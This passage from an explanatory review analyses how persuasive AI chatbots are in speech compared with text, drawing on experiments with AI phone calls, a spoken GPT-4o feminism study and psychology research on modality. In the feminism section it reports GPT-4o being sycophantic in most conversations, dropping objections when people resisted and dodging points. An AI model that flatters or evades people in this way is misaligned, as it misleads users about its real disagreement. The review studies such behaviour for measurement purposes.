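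The amount of text seemed to matter much less. In another version, the model had instructions to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive. It used 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about 18 claims instead of 26, yet belief fell by 13.8 points. The model had mostly cut friendly remarks and kept its evidence. Costello and colleagues caution that they could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. But the 95% interval for the short version runs from 1.5 points less persuasive than the standard version to 6.9 points more persuasive, so a large loss is unlikely.

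This result is easier to reconcile with the debater study than it first appears. Suppose the constrained AI's whole 4.2-point loss came from making fewer claims, and that each halving of the number of claims lowers persuasion by the same amount. Going from 37 claims to 12 is about 1.6 halvings, so each halving lowers persuasion by 2.6 points. Going from 26 to 18 would then lower it by about 1.5 points, which is about the largest drop consistent with the conspiracy experiment. The short version also replied without an artificial delay, so waiting could explain some of the difference. And unlike a dispute about the minimum wage, a conspiracy theory may depend on one or two specific points, such as why the flag on the Moon seemed to wave, that a single good fact can answer.

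### How much an AI can say out loud

The debater study's conversations had a median of six exchanges and lasted a median of 14 minutes. Six replies of 294 words make about 1,760 words from the unconstrained AI. Six replies of 55 words make about 330 from the constrained one. Suppose a spoken conversation also lasts 14 minutes, the AI talks for half of it, and it speaks at 150 words a minute:

$$7 \text{ minutes} \times 150 \text{ words per minute} = 1{,}050 \text{ words}$$

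Speech would therefore fall between the two versions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. A voice model can't deliver 294 words at once, but it also doesn't pause for 92 seconds before answering.

The speaking rate is realistic. In *Towards an Integrated Understanding of Speaking Rate in Conversation*, Yuan, Liberman and Cieri (2006) report 164 words per minute of a speaker's turn in a large collection of telephone calls, and other ways of measuring give higher figures. At 164 words a minute, the AI would say about 1,150 words in seven minutes. The assumption that it talks for half the time is less certain, because it might talk for longer or the listener might cut it off.

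The AI made about one claim per 48 words when its length was unconstrained and about one per 28 when it was constrained. At those rates, 1,050 spoken words would contain very roughly 22 to 38 claims. Assuming the same loss of 2.6 points per halving, speech would reduce the AI's effect by about 2 points at 22 claims and not at all at 38. The lower count is more plausible for ordinary conversation because dense speech is hard to follow.

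Newer models may make more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a newer chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 study, which used the same persuasion prompt. This wasn't a controlled comparison of the models, so other differences between the studies could have contributed to the increase.

Many text conversations are short enough that the model wouldn't have to cut anything to hold them by voice. Of the experiments above, only the two with the wordiest chatbots would involve more than seven minutes of talking.

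| Typed conversation | Words from the AI | Time to say them at 150 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI in the debater study | about 1,760 | 12 minutes |
| Standard conspiracy conversation | 1,226 | 8 minutes |
| Chen and colleagues' second experiment | 757 | 5 minutes |
| Chen and colleagues' first experiment | 614 | 4 minutes |
| Short conspiracy conversation | 588 | 4 minutes |
| Constrained AI in the debater study | about 330 | 2 minutes |

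Hearing isn't the main limit on how much information a voice can deliver. *A Lingering Question Addressed* (Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues, 2021) found that comprehension of recorded speech held up at 270 words a minute but dropped steeply at 315. The same people read silently at an average of 269. In principle, a voice speaking at 270 words a minute could deliver about 1,890 words in seven minutes, more than the unconstrained AI typed. But people who can follow a fast recording in a study may not tolerate an assistant that talks that fast, and a rushed voice might make them suspicious.

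Developers have good reason to make voice models say less. In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024), people rated the same GPT-4 answers as either text or speech. Listeners found the answers just as helpful and accurate as readers did, but gave them lower scores for length, amount of information and ease of understanding. Most of their complaints about length and information were that there was too much. The ratings measured what people liked, though, and an answer that listeners find too long can still persuade them.

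Current voice products often give short answers. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same message to four companies' voice and text apps, 30 times each. The median reply from Gemini was 44 words in voice and 404 in text. Grok's was 42 and 388, and Claude's was 76 and 217. Only GPT's replies were about the same length in both, at 113 and 118. Six replies of 44 words would total 264 words, fewer than the constrained AI wrote.

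That comparison probably underestimates how persuasive a voice model could be. The message described an injury after a fight, where a short, caring answer is natural, and nobody had asked the models to persuade. A 44-word reply also takes only about 18 seconds to say, so a 14-minute call has room for many more than six such replies. But if a company tests its text model with long replies and then ships a voice product that gives short ones, the product will differ from the tested model in reply length as well as voice. Even GPT, whose replies were equally long in both apps, advised the user to get medical care in all 30 text replies but only 21 of the voice replies.

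### What this suggests about text scores

If AI persuades mainly through the information it delivers, a text score will probably overstate how persuasive the same model is in speech. The size of the error depends on how much the model wrote in the text test. The unconstrained AI in the debater study moved people by about 14 points. On the rough estimates above, a talkative voice version might move them by 12, and one that said as little as the constrained AI might move them by 10. A chatbot that already kept its typed replies short may lose almost no persuasiveness in speech.

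All of this assumes that the voice itself adds nothing. A likeable tone or the feeling of talking to someone could make up for the missing facts, but in these examples it would have to add 2 to 4 points. Text experiments can't show whether it does. Hackenburg and colleagues state that they tested only typed conversation and that speech differs from it in many ways besides the rate of information. They suggest that rapport might matter more when people can hear or see each other, but note that earlier experiments with video and with sympathetic listening found little or no persuasive benefit.

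By the same arithmetic, speech could narrow the AI's lead over people. The coached debaters typed about 280 words per conversation. If they talked for half of a 14-minute call, they could say nearly four times as much, while the AI would have to cut its output by 40%. GPT-4o's weaker performance against human speakers in OpenAI's test is consistent with this, although GPT-4o was an older model.

The evidence that information drives persuasion is even weaker when the goal is to get people to act. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conditions in which people said they learned more also tended to change attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between reported learning and signing the petition was −0.15, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The information strategy still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, but a strategy that combined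 several techniques, including emotional appeals and asking for small commitments first, raised it by 23.7.

Donations may work differently from opinions. In the fourth experiment of the debater study, an AI that explained what gifts to Save the Children achieve raised donations from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers typing to similar participants. But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't limit the AI's speed or length in that experiment, so we can't tell how much of the increase depended on how much it wrote. A voice model that says far less than a chatbot could change fewer opinions and still be just as good at getting a signature or a donation.

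## Two experiments in which an AI argued politics aloud

If typed chatbots persuade people mainly by giving them information, a model that speaks should still change some minds, though it has less time to make its case. Two experiments from 2026 had people discuss politics aloud with an AI and measured their opinions before and after. In one, an AI phoned about 4,300 Americans. In the other, 452 British adults talked to an AI through a web page, and another 164 served as a control group. Opinions moved in both experiments, but neither included a group that typed.

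### Male and female voices on the phone

A team at Brigham Young University and Purdue University, led by the political scientist Ethan Busby, ran the phone study and published it in the journal *PNAS*. The team mainly wanted to learn about people. Many earlier studies had found women less politically persuasive than men on average, though the evidence is mixed. For example, readers who didn't know who had written a set of political essays found the women's essays more persuasive.

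Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, describes two possible explanations for why a speaker's gender might affect persuasion. Listeners may expect men to know about defence and women to know about health care, and give a speaker less authority when the voice doesn't fit the subject. Or men and women may argue differently, for instance in how tentatively they speak. These explanations are hard to separate with human speakers, because even trained actors struggle to keep such habits constant through a live conversation.

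Every AI caller used the same prompt but had a randomly chosen male or female voice, according to *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's own summary of the study. The system was a speech pipeline in which GPT-4o wrote the replies and one of 14 synthetic voices with various accents read them out, according to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the study.

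A pipeline is an advantage for this purpose because GPT-4o handled only text, so it couldn't adapt its arguments to whether its voice sounded male or female. Its words could still have differed slightly between the voices, since people may talk differently to a female voice and GPT-4o would respond to what they said.

The team recruited participants through the survey company Verasight in May and June 2025. Everyone first answered the same three questions about government spending on defence and on aid to the poor: whether it does more harm or good, whether it should rise or fall, and whether it strengthens democracy. The team combined the three answers on each topic into one attitude score. It then assigned half the participants to talk about defence and half about aid, balancing the groups by gender and party.

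The calls lasted two or three minutes. The AI asked what the person thought and then gave several arguments for the opposite side. Participants knew in advance that they would be dealing with an AI, although the caller didn't say it was one.

Male and female voices were about equally persuasive. With about 2,150 people per voice, a large advantage for either would have shown up. If the attitude score ran from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, the margin of error on the difference between the voices would be about 1.5 points, or 0.9 points after adjusting for first ratings that correlate with the later ones at 0.8.

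Dolan mentions two experiments from 2015 in which voters preferred candidates with lower-pitched voices and associated them with strength and competence. Those voters were judging a person, while the people on these calls were judging a case for or against spending money, which may be why a deep voice didn't help here. The study didn't compare a warm voice with a cold one or a calm voice with an urgent one, so other features of the voice could still matter.

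### Where the subject and the listener made a difference

People changed their views more after talking about defence than after talking about aid. The team assigned the topics at random, so the difference isn't due to different kinds of people discussing each one. People may hold firmer opinions about helping the poor, or GPT-4o may have had better arguments about defence, but two topics are too few to tell.

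Women also tended to change their opinions more than men did. As Век notes, this is only an association, since researchers can't assign people a gender. For example, the men in the sample may have started with stronger opinions about spending, which could explain the difference.

*The Sound of Persuasion* reports "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, and no such penalty for male voices. Век describes the same result more cautiously, as a small loss of persuasiveness that appeared in an exploratory analysis and needs further testing.

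Век's caution seems right. Splitting the sample by topic, by the side the AI took and by voice leaves only about 540 people in each group. Under the same assumptions as before, a comparison between two such groups has a margin of error of about 3 points, or 1.8 after adjustment, which is twice that of the main comparison. A researcher who checks several such pairs also has a good chance of finding a gap in one of them by luck.

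The main result doesn't rule out the penalty, though. If a female voice lost 2 points in a quarter of its calls and nothing in the rest, the overall gap between the voices would be half a point, too small for this study to detect. A company that tested a voice on only one political subject could therefore miss a weakness or strength that appears on another.

### How far did the phone calls move people?

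Век reports that the calls moved people towards the AI's side on average, but neither it nor the group's own summary gives the size of the shift. The shift may also be partly a statistical artifact, because the AI always argued against the person's existing view, so any tendency for people to give less extreme answers the second time would look like persuasion.

Suppose someone's usual rating of defence spending is 55 out of 100, but they happen to answer 60 in the first survey. The AI argues for cuts, and afterwards the person gives their usual 55. The AI appears to have moved them 5 points, even though the call had no effect. Averaging three questions reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

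A control group would drift in the same way, so subtracting its change would remove the drift. Век mentions no control group, but everyone rated both issues at the start. If they also rated both at the end, the people who talked about aid could act as the control group for defence, and vice versa. The comparison between male and female voices doesn't need a control group, since the drift should be the same for both.

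### Ten minutes of conversation about feminism

In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues used a control group and reported exact effect sizes. They asked 616 adults in the UK how far feminism had gone, on an 11-point scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). They also asked about social media and climate change, which made the feminism question less conspicuous.

They then randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups talked with GPT-4o, which was prompted to take the position that feminism had not gone far enough (151 people), that it had gone too far (137), or no position at all (164). The remaining 164 people, the control group, recorded a short spoken statement of their own views without any AI. This is a good control because saying an opinion aloud might change or harden it even if nobody answers.

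None of the prompts included an instruction to persuade. Each gave GPT-4o the topic, with instructions to keep its replies under 125 tokens (roughly 90 words) and keep the conversation going. Prompts that included a position also had an instruction to maintain it "if tenable". In most of the text experiments described earlier, the model was explicitly told to change people's minds, so this experiment is closer to an ordinary chat with an assistant that has an opinion. Its results may well understate how persuasive GPT-4o could have been if instructed to persuade.

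The conversations lasted about ten minutes and averaged about 1,310 words, counting both speakers. In the table, a negative shift means people moved towards "not far enough".

| | AI argued "not far enough" | AI had no assigned position | AI argued "too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift relative to the control group | −0.96 | −0.37 | +0.38 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.29 to −0.64 | −0.66 to −0.09 | 0.14 to 0.62 |
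| AI introduced new evidence | 98% | 73% | 88% |
| AI engaged with the person's initial reasons | 85% | 74% | 52% |
| AI was sycophantic | 87% | 98% | 87% |

The shifts are estimates for a person who started at the midpoint of the scale. The effect was different for people who started elsewhere. When GPT-4o argued that feminism had not gone far enough, the estimated shift was

$$\text{shift} = -0.96 - 0.25\,(Y_{\text{before}} - 5)$$

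where $Y_{\text{before}}$ is the person's first rating. Someone who started at 8 and so disagreed with the AI would move by about −1.71, while someone who started at 2 would move by only −0.21. People who already agree have less room to move, but Frantzi and colleagues got similar results when they left out those near the ends of the scale. So GPT-4o wasn't just encouraging people in what they already believed.

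The +0.38 for "too far" depends heavily on a decline in the control group. People who heard that argument moved up by an average of only 0.18 points, while the control group, who had just recorded their own views, moved down by 0.22.

### The model's own leaning

GPT-4o moved people towards "not far enough" even when its prompt gave it no position. Frantzi and colleagues attribute this to a tendency the model acquired in training. They also acknowledge that there may be fewer good arguments for "too far", and that people may feel some pressure to give the socially approved answer.

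The shifts of −0.96 and +0.38 average −0.29, and each is 0.67 points from that average. The results look roughly as if GPT-4o moved everyone about 0.3 points towards "not far enough", and assigning it a position moved people a further 0.67 points towards that position. When it had no assigned position, the shift was −0.37, which is close to the −0.29 average. The confidence intervals are wide enough to fit other explanations.

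This changes how to read the finding that GPT-4o was more persuasive when it argued for feminism. If Frantzi and colleagues had used the conversations without an assigned position as their control group, the shift would have been −0.59 for "not far enough" and +0.75 for "too far". "Too far" would then have had the larger effect, although the difference between the two is well within the margin of error.

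A developer testing a voice product also has to choose what the control group does. If the control group chats with the same model about the same subject, the persuasion score leaves out the effect of the model's own leaning. Users of the product are exposed to that leaning too, so a control group that doesn't discuss the subject with the model better measures the model's total influence.

### Evidence and evasion

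To find out why one position moved people further, Frantzi and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read all 452 transcripts and record which techniques GPT-4o had used. GPT-4o introduced new facts, statistics or examples in 98% of the conversations where it argued "not far enough" and 88% of those where it argued "too far". That fits the text experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's advantage to the amount of information it delivers.

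The mere presence of evidence can't account for the gap, however. If only conversations containing evidence changed anyone's mind, each of them would need to move people about 0.98 points for 98% of conversations to produce an average shift of 0.96. At that rate, the 88% would produce an average shift of 0.86, more than twice the actual 0.38. The amount or quality of the evidence might explain the rest, but Gemini recorded only whether a conversation contained any, so one statistic counted the same as twenty.

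Gemini's judgement of whether a transcript contained evidence was also its least reliable. On 19 test transcripts, it agreed with one human reader in 16 and with another in 15.

When GPT-4o argued "too far", it also hedged in 89% of conversations, compared with 56% to 66% in the other two groups, and dodged a point by changing the subject in 55%, compared with 21% to 27%. It was most evasive with people who disagreed with it, whom it had the most room to persuade. It addressed the initial reasons of only about a quarter of them, compared with 92% of the people who agreed. When it argued "not far enough", it engaged with 83% of those who disagreed.

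Because GPT-4o's position was randomly assigned, the difference in opinion change can be attributed to the position. It can't be attributed to any one technique, because all the techniques changed with the position. The evidence may have persuaded people, the evasiveness may have put them off, or both may have reflected a shortage of good arguments. Isolating the effect of evidence would require keeping the position fixed and randomly varying how many facts the AI used.

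### Feeling persuaded and being persuaded

Frantzi and colleagues also looked at sycophancy, meaning flattery and accommodation that keep the other person comfortable at the expense of real disagreement. Gemini marked nearly all the conversations as sycophantic because they showed at least two signs, such as five or more instances of excessive praise, or objections that GPT-4o dropped as soon as the person resisted. Of the people who talked to GPT-4o, 63% thought it had supported their view and 18% thought it had opposed them.

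After the conversation, people rated how persuasive they had found it on a scale from 0 to 10. Those whose conversations were sycophantic gave ratings 1.7 points higher, after adjustment for the AI's position. They also felt 1.9 points more positive afterward and rated the AI's arguments 2.65 points closer to their own beliefs. But sycophancy had no detectable association with how far their opinions moved (the estimate was −0.05 points).

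These are correlations, because nobody randomly assigned GPT-4o to flatter some people and not others. Its behaviour depended partly on theirs. A friendly, enthusiastic person might draw more praise from the AI and also rate almost any conversation higher. Sycophancy would then correlate with high ratings without causing them.

The lack of a link between sycophancy and opinion change is also uncertain. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, which left few to compare with the rest. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.54 to 0.44, so it includes effects as large as the entire shift from arguing "too far".

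The analysis also seems to have looked for movement in one direction along the feminism scale. If flattery made people more open to whatever GPT-4o was arguing, it would have lowered the ratings in one group and raised them in another, and the two changes could have cancelled out. Frantzi and colleagues did check whether flattery pushed people further towards their starting position, and found no sign of it. That is evidence against the worry that flattery entrenches people, but only weak evidence about whether flattery helps a persuader.

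There is better evidence that how persuaded people feel can differ from how much their views change. People rated GPT-4o about equally persuasive whichever position it took, even though arguing "not far enough" moved them 2.5 times as far as arguing "too far". Frantzi and colleagues assigned the positions at random, so the result doesn't depend on who happened to attract flattery. They compare the model to a poker player who gives nothing away, because it stayed just as agreeable when its arguments were weak.

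This is a problem for anyone who wants an easy way to test a voice product. Some text studies use people's ratings of how persuasive a message was instead of measuring their beliefs before and after. A developer who used such ratings here would have scored the two versions of GPT-4o about the same and missed most of the difference in their influence. User feedback could have the same weakness, since people are unlikely to complain about a pleasant conversation that changed their opinion without their noticing.

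The experiment doesn't show whether this gap is wider in speech than in text. In all three groups, the synthetic voice was instructed to "speak in a cheerful positive tone", which could have made the conversations feel more agreeable. Finding out would take a second voice with a flatter tone, or a group that read the same replies on a screen.

### The missing text group

Frantzi and colleagues conclude that the persuasive effects seen in text research persist in voice. Their experiment shows that spoken AI can change opinions, and its control group makes this much clearer than the phone study does. But it doesn't show that the effect is as large as in text, or that the models that persuade best in text would also persuade best aloud.

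A shift of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 10 is equivalent to 9.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, very close to the roughly 10 points that GPT-4o achieved in typed political conversations in 2025. This match could easily be a coincidence, because the two studies used different topics, prompts and participants. Even with the same model and voice, changing the assigned position in the feminism experiment reduced the shift from 9.6 points to 3.8.

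Both experiments also used speech pipelines, so neither tested GPT-4o's own speech, which OpenAI had compared with human voices in 2024. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. Frantzi and colleagues' pipeline waited only about 0.4 seconds before starting to reply and stopped when the person interrupted. Their experiment covered only one topic and measured opinions straight after the conversation, when text experiments suggest effects are largest.

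Their pipeline would make a text comparison fairly easy. Researchers could remove the transcription and synthetic voice, let people type, and show GPT-4o's replies on screen. The prompt and the length limit could stay the same.

Voice experiments can lose people for technical reasons. Frantzi and colleagues could use only 616 of the 870 participants who passed the first attention check. Of the other 254, 107 never opened the conversation page, and 92 opened it but never had a conversation. If a broken microphone removes people from the voice group but not from the text group, the two groups are no longer alike. Testing everyone's microphone before assigning them to a group would prevent most of this problem.

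The comparison would also need many more people. With 151 in each group, as in the "not far enough" condition, the margin of error on the difference between voice and text would be about 0.42 points. Text would have to be over 40% more or less persuasive than speech for the difference to be clear. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 2,600 people per group. The phone study had nearly that many, with about 2,150 people hearing each type of voice.

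## Experiments that presented the same case in speech and in text

Psychologists have compared spoken with written persuasion since at least the 1930s. Unlike the two studies of AI voices, their experiments include a text group, so some people hear a case, others read it, and everyone then answers the same question. Neither medium is consistently more persuasive. Speech tends to do better when the message is easy to follow, the speaker is likeable or the subject is new, and text does better when the argument is hard to take in. Most of the evidence is about persuasion by humans, because the experiments with machines are much smaller.

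### Political videos and their transcripts

The most precise estimates come from Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. They ran two experiments with 7,609 Americans and 72 short clips: 48 professional political ads on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage, and 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. Each person was given three or four topics and, for each one, was randomly assigned to watch the video, read a transcript or get no message. The transcripts contained every spoken word and described the important images, so readers and viewers got nearly the same information.

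Wittenberg and colleagues measured whether people believed that the event in the clip had happened, for instance that Senator Bernie Sanders had called for free public college. They separately measured whether people agreed that public college should be free. The table shows both measures in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Political ads | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Video minus text, belief that the event happened | 0.26 (0.23 to 0.30) | 0.28 (0.23 to 0.33) |
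| Video minus text, agreement with the message | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.16) |
| Text minus no message, agreement with the message | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.11) | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) |

Video made events much more believable but only slightly increased agreement. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, video's advantage in agreement is about 2 or 3 points. The larger effect on belief could matter for faked recordings of real people, although all the clips in these experiments were genuine. It matters little for a chatbot that argues in its own voice, because the listener doesn't have to decide whether an event took place.

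"Minimal" fairly describes video's advantage in points, but the transcripts also had small effects. Adding the last two rows gives video a total effect of about 0.15 for the ads and 0.25 for the COVID-19 clips, roughly twice the effect of the text. This makes the result hard to apply to a chatbot that moves people 10 points in text. On video, the same chatbot would move people 12 or 13 points if sound and pictures add a fixed amount, or 20 if they double the effect. The two experiments fit a fixed amount slightly better, since the COVID-19 transcripts were twice as persuasive as the ad transcripts while the extra effect of video grew by only about a third. But the intervals are too wide to tell which is right.

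The experiments also can't separate the effect of a speaker's voice from that of the speaker's face, the music or the pictures. Wittenberg and colleagues expect that a proper article would do better than a transcript, which would shrink video's lead. But participants in their experiments had to look at whatever they were shown. On social media, people may stop for a video and scroll past text, so video could have more influence there than it did in the experiments.

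In a 2023 dissertation, *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, Wittenberg surveyed people twice and could still detect persuasion from both video and text several days later.

### An argument that readers could follow and listeners couldn't

An older theory by the psychologist William McGuire helps explain why speech might help persuasion in some cases and hurt it in others. To be persuaded by an argument, a person has to take it in and then accept it. Readers can slow down and reread a difficult sentence, so text should help them take in the argument. A speaker may seem more present or engaging than a page, which could help listeners accept the argument.

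A 1952 experiment by Haugh fits this theory. Students learned more about minority groups from reading but changed their opinions more after listening. The difference in opinion change was only borderline significant. All of the students read on one day and listened on the next, so the order may have affected the results.

In *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, Chaiken (1975) tested the theory by varying how hard the message was to understand. The 252 students thought they were evaluating a law school's training programme. They read background on a company that had failed to pay its unionised workers a Christmas bonus, then watched, heard or read a supposed law student's argument that the company owed the workers nothing. The recordings lasted about seven minutes, and readers had seven minutes with the text. Another 47 students gave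 their opinion without receiving the argument.

Both versions of the argument had about 955 words and made the same points. The difficult version had longer sentences, averaging about 30 words compared with about 20 in the easy one, and used rarer words, such as "wage accretion" instead of "wage increase". The table shows how far students moved towards the company's side, compared with the control group, on a 15-point scale.

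| Medium | Easy version | Difficult version |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.94 | 4.73 |
| Audio | 3.75 | 2.32 |
| Video | 4.78 | 3.02 |

The difficult version moved readers twice as far as listeners, a difference of 2.4 points, while the easy version moved listeners 0.8 points further than readers. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 1.4 points on the difference between any two groups, so text's lead is clear but audio's could be chance. There is much stronger evidence that difficulty changed how the media compared (p < 0.001).

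Readers also understood more, recalling an average of 2.37 of the speaker's arguments, compared with 1.98 for listeners and 1.92 for viewers. People who heard or watched the difficult version found the experience particularly unpleasant. Recall and pleasantness predicted opinion change about equally well. But students answered the questions on recall and pleasantness after giving their opinion, so some may have called the experience pleasant because the speaker had already convinced them.

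With the easy version in Chaiken's experiment, audio's lead over text was a little less than half of video's. If the same were true of the clips in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, sound alone would add only about 1 point on a 100-point scale. This is a rough guess, because both of the leads in Chaiken's experiment are imprecise.

Chaiken also tested delivery, which OpenAI's red teamers would later worry about. An amateur actor recorded each version twice, once confidently and once hesitantly, and students clearly noticed the difference. Among those who heard or watched the speaker, the confident delivery moved opinions 3.8 points and the hesitant one 3.2. The margin of error on that difference is about 1 point, so confidence may have had no effect or may have added as much as half of the hesitant speaker's effect. This is only loosely relevant to the red teamers' concern, because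 the actor was making an ordinary legal argument, not telling emotional lies.

### Likeable speakers and unlikeable ones

People also learn something about a speaker from a voice or face, and they may not like it. *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, a textbook chapter by Stiff and Mongeau (2016), describes a 1983 study in which Chaiken and Alice Eagly varied how likeable a speaker was. The likeable speaker was more persuasive on video than in writing, while the reverse was true for the unlikeable speaker. Two studies from the 1970s found a similar pattern for trustworthiness. Live and video messages drew more attention to the speaker, which helped speakers people trusted and hurt those they didn't.

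This looks like an advantage for a company with a voice product, which can choose a voice that most users like or let each user pick one. A human campaigner can't change voices between phone calls. But a voice that most users like could still put off some listeners, and a score averaged over all users wouldn't show that.

The type of message matters too. In a 2008 study by Braverman, informational messages were more persuasive in writing, while personal testimonials were more persuasive in audio. Stiff and Mongeau suggest that readers had more opportunity to think about the information, while a recorded testimonial conveyed emotion that text couldn't. If so, speech may be a poor fit for supplying a lot of facts, the strategy that has worked best for AI in most text experiments. Speech might be better suited to a chatbot that tells stories, although AI, unlike a person giving a testimonial,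 has no experience of its own to describe.

The effect of small changes in wording can also depend on the medium. *An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality* compared powerful and powerless speech in print, audio and video. Powerless speech typically includes hesitations and phrases such as "sort of". The medium changed how much the style affected people's attitudes towards the speaker's recommendation, but not its effect on their opinion of the speaker. A developer who measured only whether users liked a voice could therefore miss a change in its influence.

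The evidence is mixed on whether video or speech works better than text for people with less education, who may read less comfortably. Stiff and Mongeau cite a 2009 study in which people with no more than a high school education remembered more news from television than from print, while people with advanced degrees remembered more from print. But in *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention*, a Dutch trial of an obesity prevention programme, education made no detectable difference to how well either version worked. That trial measured body mass index, diet and exercise, not attitudes.

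### New technologies sound better than they read

Speech can also change how people feel about a subject when nobody is arguing for either side. In *Language modality influences risk perception*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2023) gave people descriptions of technologies that listed both advantages and disadvantages. Some people read the description, and others heard a recording of it read in a neutral tone. Everyone then rated the technology's benefits and risks from 1 to 9.

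The table shows the average benefit rating minus the average risk rating. A higher number means a more favourable view.

| Experiment | People | Heard | Read | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, new technologies | 202 | 2.37 | 1.62 | 0.75 |
| Second, new technologies | 389 | 2.03 | 1.50 | 0.53 |
| Third, new technologies | 393 | 1.28 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Third, familiar technologies | 393 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

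The new technologies included vaccine strips and a power mat, while the familiar ones were nuclear energy, pesticides and genetically modified food. Geipel and colleagues preregistered the third experiment, and its 95% interval for new technologies runs from about 0.45 to 1.54. The intervals from the first two experiments only just exclude zero. The first experiment also had 88 listeners and 114 readers after exclusions, so technical problems may have removed more people from one group than the other. The later experiments had nearly equal groups and found the same pattern.

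Converting the ratings to a 0-to-100 scale allows comparison with a persuasion score. The average change per rating is then about 5, 3 and 6 points in the three experiments. That's more than the 2 or 3 points that video added in the political experiments, even though these listeners saw no video of the speaker.

Geipel and colleagues think that speech made people feel warmer towards the new technologies, and that people then relied on this feeling to judge risk and benefit. Listeners did report liking the technologies more than readers did, but liking a technology is so similar to thinking its benefits outweigh its risks that it's hard to show that one caused the other. Listeners may instead have paid less attention and so given less weight to the disadvantages. They reported feeling less involved in the task than readers did, although they were not consistently worse at recognising facts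 from the descriptions.

The two explanations have different implications for persuasion by voice. If speech makes people warmer towards anything new, it should help a salesperson promote an unfamiliar product and hinder someone who warns against it. If speech instead makes people think less critically, it could help both. These experiments can't show which explanation is right, because every description was balanced.

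The lack of an effect for familiar technologies matters for political persuasion because most people already have feelings about immigration or the minimum wage, as they do about nuclear power. A test on such topics could find that voice adds nothing, while the same voice might make a new investment product seem more attractive. Familiarity may not fully explain the result, though. People also rated the familiar technologies as considerably riskier than the new ones, and the researchers couldn't randomly decide which technologies were familiar.

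### Why people disagree better aloud

A recording lacks the back-and-forth of a real-time voice conversation. Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans, in *Speaking Makes Disagreement More Constructive Than Writing*, studied 1,842 conversations between people who disagreed. Those who spoke reported more understanding and less conflict than those who wrote. They also had a better impression of each other and ended up with more similar attitudes.

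In the first experiment, 146 pairs of people at an American university discussed a subject on which they held strong, opposing views, such as lowering the legal drinking age to 17. They communicated over Skype by text, voice or video. Each person had up to three minutes to state a position, and the pair then had three minutes to discuss it. Later experiments separately changed how long the conversation was, how interactive it was, and whether people had to respond at the same time.

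This is good news for people who want to argue more constructively, but it isn't quite evidence that speech makes a persuader more effective. If two people start at 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale and finish at 40 and 60, their attitudes are 20 points closer, but the average is still 50 and neither side has gained. An AI instructed to defend one position won't move toward the other person's view, which might make that person less willing to move toward the AI's.

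Part of the benefit of speech also came from word choice. Speakers used more receptive language than writers, which signals openness to the other view, for instance by acknowledging a good point. Bevis and colleagues found that this language predicted a constructive conversation more strongly in writing than in speech.

A language model doesn't have to be blunter in text than in speech, so this part of the advantage speech has among humans could disappear. GPT-4o was already very agreeable in the feminism experiment, so a lack of politeness can hardly have made it less persuasive.

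An AI's persuasiveness may also depend less on whether people feel understood than on the information it supplies. Hackenburg and colleagues identified that information as the likely reason AI was more persuasive than people in typed conversations. Speech could therefore make a conversation with an AI more pleasant without making it more persuasive.

People don't seem to anticipate these effects. When they expected a disagreement, 84% said they would rather write than speak, and they wrongly believed that speaking would be less constructive. Users' guesses about which medium will influence them are therefore a poor substitute for measuring the influence.

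### A camera recommendation from a machine

Studies of whether voice agents persuade better than text agents have had mixed results, and the quality of the synthetic speech may be one reason. *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent recommended a camera to 212 people. Some used text, some heard a standard synthetic voice, and some heard a voice whose prosody fitted what the user already knew. People fit their prosody to a listener's knowledge by stressing new information. If a customer has just asked about the battery, for example, a salesperson stresses "twelve hours" and not "battery".

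People who heard the fitted voice had a better opinion of the camera's brand than those who used text. Statistically, how human the agent seemed and how personal the recommendation felt accounted for much of the voice's effect on brand attitude. This suggests that how a machine speaks can matter even when it makes a simple recommendation, though other synthetic voices might not beat text.

The sample is small for this kind of comparison. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 71 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about a third of a standard deviation. An experiment this size would usually miss an advantage as small as the one for political video, about 0.1 standard deviations. Small experiments also tend to overestimate the significant differences they find, because only large estimates reach statistical significance.

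A camera recommendation is also an easy message for speech because it's short, the brand may be unfamiliar, and few people have strong feelings about it. Someone who prefers a brand after a pleasant recommendation might still not change their mind about taxes.

### What 24 people can and can't show

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, used the same language model, GPT-5, in text and audio to argue against people's views on statements such as "Social media are making people stupid". Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of the AI's four messages and at the end, so the researchers could see when people changed their minds as well as how far.

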